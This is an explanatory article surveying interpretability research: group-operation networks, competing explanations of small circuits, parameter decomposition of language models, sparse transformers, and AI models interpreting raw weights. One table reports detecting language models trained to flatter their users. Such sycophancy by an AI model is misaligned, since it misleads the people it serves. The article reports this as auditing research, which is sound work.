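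For a representation that can, we place the cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each shuffle is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which we can describe with a 2 × 2 matrix. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Both representations are irreducible, meaning we can't break them into smaller ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with matrices up to 6 × 6.

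### Matrices or card positions

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks learn these matrices. On their account, the network looks up a matrix for each of the two inputs and multiplies them. It then scores every possible answer by multiplying the product by the matrix that undoes that answer and adding up the numbers on the diagonal. If the answer is right, the result is the matrix that changes nothing, and for the triangle its diagonal adds up to 1 + 1 = 2. A wrong answer leaves a rotation, which gives −1, or a reflection, which gives 0, so the right answer gets the highest score.

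In one S5 network, the sign representation and the 4 × 4 standard representation together explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. The weights for each input could have varied in 120 independent ways but varied in only 17, which matches the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix plus the sign. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign, and two never switched on.

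Chughtai and colleagues then removed the part of the hidden activations that matched the standard matrix of the combined shuffle. The network's loss, a measure of error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 it would have had by giving every answer the same score. Removing the parts they considered noise did not increase the loss.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that the input a neuron received from either shuffle took only a few distinct values. In the simplest case, all the shuffles that move a certain card to the same place, such as the first card to third place, gave the same value. Such a set of shuffles is a coset.

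Here is how such a neuron could work with three cards. Suppose its job is to test whether the card that starts in position 1 ends in position 3:

- The first shuffle contributes 2, 0 or −2, depending on whether it moves this card to position 1, 2 or 3.
- The second shuffle contributes −2, 0 or 2, depending on whether it is the card in position 1, 2 or 3 that it moves to position 3.

If the first shuffle leaves the card in position 1 and the second moves it from there to position 3, the neuron's total input is 2 − 2 = 0. The two contributions cancel exactly when the card ends in position 3. Otherwise, this neuron or a partner with the opposite weights switches on, which counts as evidence against every answer that moves the card from position 1 to position 3. With five cards, 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any shuffle.

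More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks followed this pattern at least partly, and most followed it almost exactly. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S5. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the networks stored matrices or multiplied them.

The networks' scores could not settle the disagreement. For three cards, the diagonal of a shuffle's matrix always adds up to the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. The sum is 3 − 1 = 2 for changing nothing, 1 − 1 = 0 for a swap and 0 − 1 = −1 for a rotation. A network that counted how many cards each answer puts in the right place would therefore rank the answers in the same order as the matrix method. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between shared cosets and these diagonal sums.

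### How the neurons work together

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons combine to produce the right answer.

The matrix account did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied, only about 11% of the variation in the standard neurons' activations corresponded to the product, while most of the rest reflected the two inputs separately. The coset account constrained the neurons' values too little. If we replace 2, 0 and −2 in the example above with 2, 0.01 and 0, the contributions still cancel only when the card ends in position 3. But the neuron now hardly reacts if the first shuffle moves the card to position 2 and the second takes the card from position 3. We can't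 tell from the coset pattern alone whether such a network would work.

The triangle shows how both accounts can describe the same neuron. If we turn it so that one corner is halfway up, its corners can have heights of 2, 0 and −2, the same values as in the coset neuron. A neuron that measures the height of one corner after a shuffle uses entries of the shuffle's matrix, and it gives the same value to every shuffle that moves this corner to the same place. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights always have this form if they fit both earlier descriptions.

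The neurons form a complete set, which the earlier accounts had missed. With three cards, there is one neuron for each of the nine combinations of starting and final position, and all nine use the same heights. The first shuffle puts each card at a certain height. For each possible answer, the card would have to be at a particular height for the second shuffle to take it to the right place. If the card is higher than that, a neuron switches on and lowers that answer's score by the difference.

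The right answer scores 0 because all three pairs of heights match. A wrong answer gets at least two cards wrong. If it swaps the cards at heights 2 and 0, the differences are 2 − 0 = 2 and 0 − 2 = −2, so one neuron switches on and the answer scores −2. The differences always add up to zero, so every wrong answer has at least one positive difference. The other wrong answers score −2 or −4. These scores depend only on how an answer differs from the right one, not on which two shuffles the network received.

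This account also explains why networks learned the standard representation more often than another representation of S5 that also uses 4 × 4 matrices, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. In place of the triangle's three corners, the standard representation needs five points, while the other needs at least ten. A complete set therefore takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

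### Proofs as a measure of explanations

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues used an idea that Jason Gross and others had developed for a different task. If we really understand a network, we should be able to prove something about its accuracy with less work than running it on every input. The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, using the points and heights found in the real network's weights.
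2. Calculate the right answer's lead over every other answer in the idealised network. One pair of inputs is enough, because the lead is the same for all pairs.
3. Use the weights to calculate how much smaller the lead could be in the real network.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which some lead must remain. The real network is certain to be right on these.

For example, if the idealised lead is 10 and the real network's lead could be at most 3 smaller, the network's answer must be right. If the real lead could be as much as 12 smaller, the proof fails for that pair, although the network may still be right. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, but it normally makes the possible difference so large that the guarantee is useless.

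Researchers trained 100 networks on the group S5. Running a network on every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds on average, while proving a lower bound on its accuracy took 0.75 seconds. For the 55 networks that fitted the explanation, the proofs guaranteed an average accuracy of 91.7%. For the other 45, they guaranteed essentially nothing, which brought the overall average down to 50.4%. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

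In some of the 45 networks where the explanation failed, the neurons did not all use the same heights, and these networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. Others lacked neurons for some combinations of positions. Yet all 100 networks fitted both of the earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so those descriptions could not have been used to detect that nearly half worked differently. The explanation also failed for 48% of networks trained on shuffles of four cards and 78% trained on the even shuffles of five cards.

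The times do not include the work of finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran an automated search several times for each network and kept the version that gave the best guarantee. Saving a second and a half is unimportant in itself, although the advantage should grow for larger groups. A useless guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since someone might find a better way to turn the explanation into a proof, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge about their coset proofs.

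Experiments that interfere with a network turned out to be weaker evidence in the other direction. Stander and colleagues had altered their networks in several ways and found the effects that the coset account predicts. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the coset account can't be true of these networks. They reacted in much the same way:

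| Change | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The coset account could have failed these tests, but passing them does little to support it.

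In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose judging explanations by how faithful and how complex they are. The proofs allow a similar judgment, because a tighter guarantee suggests a more faithful explanation and a faster proof suggests a more concise one.

### What the weights settled about these networks

Having all the weights let researchers check each claim about a neuron and eventually discover how the neurons work together in about half of the S5 networks. They still don't fully understand the rest, even though they know every weight.

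Theory has since explained part of the pattern. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an idealised form of training for networks whose neurons square their input. It proved that each neuron almost always ends up using a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proved that networks starting from extremely small weights learn one representation at a time.

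He and colleagues could explain how all the neurons combine, but only for groups in which order doesn't matter, such as addition on a clock. For 3 + 5 on a clock with 15 hours, their theory predicts a bonus of 2 points for the right answer, 8. It also predicts a bonus of 1 point each for 6 and 10, because they are double the inputs, which we wouldn't guess from the task.

Knowing the general method doesn't tell us which representations a particular network uses. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 from different random starts, and the networks differed in how many representations they used and which ones. The researchers could identify the representations that mattered from the scores alone, so an outsider with access to the scores could do the same without recovering any weights. However, Wu and colleagues needed the weights to find out whether the neurons form a complete set.

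### Tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network

In the group case, better analysis eventually reconciled the two explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the tests interpretability researchers normally use always leave just one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and otherwise 0. The network was small enough for them to search through possible explanations systematically.

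There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check that the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Explaining the network means saying which steps it uses and where they happen.

Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when they remove everything else, and then work out what each neuron in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logical step whose result followed from the steps before it, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

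One reason explanations differ is that a neuron's activation can support more than one label. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is on when at least one input is 1, but if we count only activations above 1.5, it is on only when both are. The rest of the circuit may rule out some labels, but often more than one still fits.

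Other researchers start with an algorithm and search for neurons that could carry it out. To test a match, they run the network on one input, replace some activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons that passed the test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

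The problem got worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond the fourth did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

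These counts are of possible explanations, and don't mean that the network computes XOR in 45,543 different ways. The weights determine the network's activations on every input and the result of every intervention, so researchers who know the weights can't disagree about either. They can still disagree about which simplified description should count as the explanation. A circuit that works alone may also contribute little when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would require researchers to account for the parts of the network they leave out.

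Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem, because several were often equally simple. The proof test would not help much here either, because XOR has only four basic inputs and checking them all already takes very little computation.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether we need a unique explanation at all. If we only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough. This seems right for many practical purposes, but if two explanations agree on every test so far and predict different behaviour after retraining or on unusual inputs, we would need to know which to trust.

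### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to this problem by asking the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, without specifying what that way is. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

Their method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden activations into another's. If the variants of network A are usually more similar to each other than to network B, A and B probably work differently. If they are more similar to each other only about half the time, A and B probably work the same way. The method turns this into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the comparison can't distinguish the networks.

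Comparing whole families of variants makes sense because even networks that compute the same function can have very different activations, as the auxiliary features described earlier show.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on 100 networks for each of six known algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted the numbers. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected partial similarities.

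Researchers also compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models solve this task in one way and the Pythia models in another. The average similarity scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. But two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers aren't sure why.

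If a small model and a large one work the same way, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one, though someone still has to explain one of them. The method for comparing them also requires activations from both networks and knowledge of which components matter for the task. An outsider with only a functionally equivalent copy of a private network therefore couldn't use it to check whether the original works the same way.

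### Wiring diagrams of brains and chips

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they map a connectome, the complete wiring diagram of a brain or part of one. A connectome shows which neurons connect and roughly how strongly, but it usually leaves out how each neuron responds to its inputs.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built artificial networks with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting system. They set the unknown properties by training the networks to detect motion in videos. The networks' activity agreed with many earlier measurements from real flies. This is strong evidence that wiring can be very informative, but the researchers also needed to know or guess what the system was for.

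In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) showed that knowing a network's wiring and task may not be enough to predict its internal activity. They trained artificial networks to copy the output of another network with the same connections but unknown neuron properties. The copies could match its output but differ in their internal activity, just as rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its activation but not the network's output. Recording a small share of the neurons was often enough to predict the activity of the rest.

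Someone who has recovered an artificial network exactly doesn't have this problem, so a computer chip may be the closest comparison. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early video games. They knew every connection between its roughly 3,500 transistors and could record each transistor's state at every moment.

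"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether the chip could still start three games. A little under half of the transistors made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. Some stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors do small, general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that happen to matter for that game, but a researcher who didn't know how chips work might call them "Donkey Kong transistors". The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it didn't show what any of them did.

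## Splitting a language model's known weights into mechanisms

Jonas and Kording knew where each transistor began and ended, but researchers who study language models have to find the parts of the computation before they can ask what each part does. This is because a neuron often does several unrelated jobs and often shares a job with many other neurons. Most researchers look for these parts in the activations, but a newer method is to look for them in the weights.

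### What activations leave out

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to being inside an open bracket. The direction shows what the layer represents, but not how earlier weights produce that representation or how later weights use it. A transcoder imitates the layer's computation with its own weights, so it may get the same results in a different way. Someone who studied the transcoder could make the same mistake as someone who studied the five-neuron version of the two-neuron distance network.

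Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that if we don't know what a model's weights do, it is hard to edit them with predictable results or to anticipate how the model will handle unfamiliar kinds of text. They therefore split the model's own weights into simple parts. Any selection of these parts is a set of weights that the same architecture could have, so there is no separate replacement network to explain.

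### Splitting a 2 × 2 matrix

Suppose a layer turns two inputs into two outputs, 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. Here is one way to split its weight matrix:

| | First row | Second row | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | Produces both outputs |
| Part A | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | Reads x₁ + x₂ and adds twice that to both outputs |
| Part B | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Reads x₁ − x₂, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second |

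Both parts have rank one, so each computes a single number from the input and outputs a fixed vector multiplied by that number. For the input (1, 1), the whole matrix and part A both give (4, 4), while part B gives (0, 0), so we could delete part B without changing the result. For (1, −1), only part B matters. Both inputs use all four of the original weights, so we couldn't have found these parts by looking for unused weights.

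We could also split the matrix by column, into one part with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). For the input (1, 1), we would need both parts, because they give (3, 1) and (1, 3). The best split depends on the network's inputs as well as its weights. Parts A and B are the better description if the layer mostly receives inputs like (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the columns are better if it mostly receives (1, 0) and (0, 1).

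### How the method finds the parts

Bushnaq and colleagues want the parts to meet four requirements:

1. Parameter-faithful: the parts add up to the original weights.
2. Minimal: as few parts as possible matter on any one input.
3. Mechanistically faithful: the parts that matter on an input produce the original output, whichever of the other parts are present.
4. Simple: each part does as little as possible.

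The method starts with random rank-one parts for each weight matrix and adjusts them by training. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns. A remainder makes up any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its parts, and a penalty keeps the remainder small.

A second neural network uses the model's activations to estimate how much each part matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0, removing some or all of that part shouldn't change the output. If it is 1, the part has to stay at full strength. Another penalty pushes the estimates towards 0, so that as few parts as possible count as important.

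To check the estimates, the method weakens or removes the supposedly unimportant parts, which is called ablation, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. Some ablations are random. For others, an optimiser searches for the combination that changes the predictions most, which is why the method is called adversarial parameter decomposition.

Removing all the unimportant parts at once would miss parts that cancel each other out. Suppose we add two parts to the matrix above, one with (1, 1) in both rows and the other with (−1, −1) in both rows. For the input (1, 1), they contribute (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so removing both changes nothing. But an adversary could remove only the second, which would change the output from (4, 4) to (6, 6). Both parts would then have to count as important, so training would tend to eliminate them.

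The adversary also prevents a kind of memorisation. Without it, the method could create a separate part for each training text that produces the right output for that text and counts as unimportant on all others. These parts would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without showing how the model works. The adversary can expose them by switching on the parts for other texts, which ruins the output.

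Limiting each part to rank one does not guarantee that it is simple. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some parts had one function when the number they computed from their input was positive and an unrelated function when it was negative. They therefore penalized one part that matters on half of all tokens more heavily than a pair of parts that each matter on a quarter.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

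The researchers tested the method on a language model they had trained, with four layers and 67 million weights. They split all 24 matrices in its attention and neuron layers but left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, which hold more than half of the weights. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts ended up in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token.

The model's loss was 2.72 with all the parts at full strength and no remainder, compared with 2.71 for the original. It rose to 2.94 with only the parts that mattered at each token, about the same as the original's loss after 12% of its training. The parts together therefore contain most of what the model learned, but the few that matter at each token leave out a noticeable share of it.

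Transcoders leave things out too. When the researchers replaced all four neuron layers at once, parameter decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. Some of this advantage arose because the researchers had trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations, but the parts to reproduce the model's final predictions. When they also trained the transcoders on the final predictions, the best of them beat parameter decomposition.

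Their success depended on the test conditions, though. A transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that include errors from transcoders in earlier layers. This is how much the loss increased in each case:

| Method | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
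| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders trained with earlier errors had learned to correct for them, which the model's own layers never had to do. Parameter decomposition gave similar results in both conditions, which suggests it stays closer to the original computation.

### Whether the parts make sense

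Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether each part responds to a recognisable kind of text. They showed a language model several passages on which a part mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Once they ignored importance estimates below 0.1, the parts scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, and better than those of transcoders trained on final predictions. A high score shows that the passages on which a part matters have something in common, but it doesn't show what the part does with them.

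Larger transcoders tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In a small transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large. When parameter decomposition had eight times as many parts available, 2.7% of the parts in the smaller decomposition had more than one close match in the larger one. The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the one above.

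Repeated runs gave less encouraging results. The researchers split the same model several times from different random starts and matched each part with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.48 for the directions the parts write to and 0.52 for those they read from. Features from ordinary transcoders agreed better, at 0.81 for transcoders that imitate a single layer. Every run used the same weights, so this is another case where known weights allow more than one explanation.

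Some of this disagreement is harmless. Suppose a layer copies two numbers, x₁ and x₂, unchanged. We could split it into one part that copies x₁ and another that copies x₂, or into one part for their sum and another for their difference. If the inputs vary in every direction, neither split is more correct. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) point out that only the sum of the parts is meaningful in such cases. Other differences may come from incomplete training or from parts that don't match the original computation, and we can't tell which from the similarity scores.

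### Attention spread over several heads

In the second layer of this model, the decomposition contains one query part and one key part that direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Researchers usually treat each head as a unit, and they might call one of the layer's six heads the "previous-token head" because it gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Both the query part and the key part matter at nearly every token. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query part made almost no difference.

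A more specialised query part in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with two key parts, one for "it" and one that responds mostly to "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", mainly in one head but also in a second. The detector is crude, and a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Following a prediction through the model

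After the words "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the parts behind this prediction and found two main paths. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing a single part from the first path changed the model's top prediction to "his".

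The number of parts in this circuit depends on how strict the test is. With everything else switched off, six parts gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when an adversary could choose which of the other parts to switch back on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six parts that produce "her" can't counteract those that raise the probability of other words. With a circuit of 150 parts, the probability under the adversarial test was 0.443, although the researchers didn't work out what all 150 do.

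They repeated the analysis with "The prince lost", for which the model predicts "his". The circuit had 160 parts, 95 of which were also in the princess circuit. Six parts were again enough to produce the prediction with everything else off. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only these six parts, the model still predicted "his", which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns.

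A third circuit, with 158 parts, closes an angle bracket after "u, v" in a mathematical expression. Removing two of its parts lowered the probability of the correct symbol from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model instead predicted other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. These two parts therefore seem to determine which kind of bracket to close. The attention layers work partly in sequence, since information that arrives through the second layer's attention helps the third layer locate the opening bracket.

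### Editing a part by hand

If researchers know what a part reads and writes, they should be able to change what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but mostly ignores colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes to with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. As they had predicted, the edit made "o" much more likely after these characters.

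The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only ten, it had fewer side effects on the text around emoticons but not on text in general. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case, because several parts of the model were devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

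The experiment is better evidence about the explanation than about editing. Researchers can also change behaviour by adding a direction to a model's activations, but they have to add it every time the model runs. In this experiment, the researchers knew which weights to change and what would happen because they knew what the part did.

### What is still missing

A circuit diagram shows how strongly one part of the model influences another on a particular sentence, but not how those effects combine, so we can't calculate the model's output from the diagram alone. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how the parts interact inside the neurons' activation functions, where much of the computation happens.

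The parts also don't fully meet the third requirement. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts ruins the model's predictions. Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, because an adversary can remove all the tiny effects that push in one direction and leave those that push in the other. But the researchers don't know how much robustness is enough, and they have no general measure of how simple a part is.

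The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Based on the reported dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. Training it probably took more computation than training the language model did.

### Splitting only what a task uses

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey showed that researchers can avoid most of this computation by studying one kind of input at a time. Their targeted version finds the parts that the model uses on chosen texts and leaves everything else in one large remainder. It also trains on general text, with the remainder switched on, because otherwise the parts could have arbitrary effects on inputs outside the target.

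They used it to find the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made of only these parts gave predictions fairly close to the original's on CSS, but did badly on English and other programming languages.

The saving also let them study a model with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its token matrices, about three times as many as in the smaller model. They looked at how it completes two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing the parts specific to these lines erased both completions with almost no effect on other text. When they swapped the directions that two pairs of parts write to, the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", even in the middle of ordinary code. The method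 had not trained the parts to be swapped, so this is strong evidence that the researchers understood them correctly. However, they tried only these two pairs, and memorised phrases are an easy case.

The targeted decomposition takes less compute than the full one, but it is coarser. On the two Python lines, the four-layer model uses 1,708 parts from the full decomposition, but the targeted version found only 77. Parts that always act together on the target texts can merge into one. If the model has two ways of doing the same job, one of them may be left in the remainder, and the CSS results showed signs of this. Someone who wanted to erase dangerous knowledge could then miss a second copy. They would also have to know what to look for, whereas a full decomposition might reveal something unexpected.

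### Training models that are easier to read

Another approach is to train a model whose weights need no splitting. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

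They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One circuit uses nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In it, one neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

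A different circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the result is above a threshold. For example, if one opening bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, a threshold of 0.15 separates the two cases. Two opening brackets among 100 tokens would give only 0.02, which is below the threshold, so the model should make mistakes on long lists. Gao and colleagues found that it did, and that ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

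That successful prediction is more convincing than the small size of the circuits. To isolate a circuit, the researchers held everything outside it at its average activation, which is only one way of removing the rest of the network. The six-part pronoun circuit also passed a test when everything else was removed in one particular way, but it failed an adversarial test. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, and they acknowledge that they need stricter tests.

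In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined whether single weights in such models have understandable roles. They set one weight to zero at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when this affected the predictions, and tested the rule on new text. For example, zeroing one weight affected predictions at the words "import" and "from". They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in the model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

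These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. They also can't refer to meaning or to long stretches of text, so the true shares may be higher. Still, the low figures for ordinary models support the case for splitting matrices, since a matrix can consist of simple parts even when none of its entries has a simple role, as in the 2 × 2 example.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the most capable models ever to be built this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small networks that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar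 experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

### What an outsider would need

All these methods require white-box access. Parameter decomposition runs a model on billions of tokens while altering its weights, and only a developer can decide to train a sparse model. An outsider would have to recover the weights first. Even the four-layer model has about 40 times as many weights as the largest network that Goldfeder and colleagues recovered, and it has attention layers, which their method has not been shown to handle.

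Someone who recovered such a model might not need its exact weights to find its parts. Carlini and colleagues proved that no one can tell from a transformer's outputs how its hidden vector is rotated. But a rank-one part is still rank one after a rotation, and removing it has the same effect on the predictions, so an outsider could find parts that respond to the same text and have the same functions as the original's. A copy that only matched the original's outputs might be made of entirely different parts.

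## Tests of language models as readers of raw weights

Splitting a model into parts takes a lot of computation, and someone still has to work out what the parts do. A much simpler idea is to print a network's weights as text and ask a language model to explain them. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had explained several small networks this way. They called reading, writing and editing weights directly "weight-space programming". If the method works reliably, anyone who recovered a network's weights could have an explanation within an hour.

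### What Astra recognised

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the original results. These are the ones about reading:

| Networks | Weights in each | Help allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that play simple video games | About 17,000 | None | Named all four games |
| Three that draw a shape | 23,824 | None | Named all three shapes |
| Three language models, middle layers only | 7.2 million | Python | Named the training language in 6 of 6 attempts |
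| Pairs of language models, one trained to flatter its user | 270 million | Python | Failed in all 4 attempts |
| The same kind of pairs | 270 million | Python and attention patterns | Right for all 3 pairs |

Astra also listed all the attention heads that copy earlier text in the three language models, and no others. It found them by multiplying weight matrices, a published method that wasn't in the prompt. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on accounts of people doing the same.

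The Alan Turing Institute repeated the game and shape tests within days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. Astra named the right shape in 9 of 9 attempts, and Claude in 8 of 9. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement, both models' accuracy fell to chance. The prompt and the size of the network had not changed, so the models must have used the arrangement of the weights.

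Smaller models can do some of this too, but a single success can be misleading. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reported that a model running on a laptop could interpret one of the original examples. When Goworek and colleagues tested the same model many times, it named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 with shuffled weights.

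### A map in the first layer

Naming a game takes less understanding than it seems to. The models were told in the prompt that each input to these networks stands for one square of a 10 × 10 board and one kind of object, such as an obstacle or a reward. If an object never appears on a square during training, the weights from that input hardly change, so they stay small. The sizes of the first-layer weights therefore form a map of where each kind of object appeared. The programmer Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code can draw this map, and a person can easily spot Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

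To see whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that weren't in the original study. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described moving down past hazards to a target on the bottom row, but it never identified the target as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time.

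Kundu removed the map by using Atari networks that read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of a board. Opus 5.5 still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, perhaps helped by published lists of what many of those bytes mean. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. It did much worse on three language models trained on Python, English and Japanese in Latin letters. In all 15 runs it found the attention head that copies earlier text but said the training language was English.

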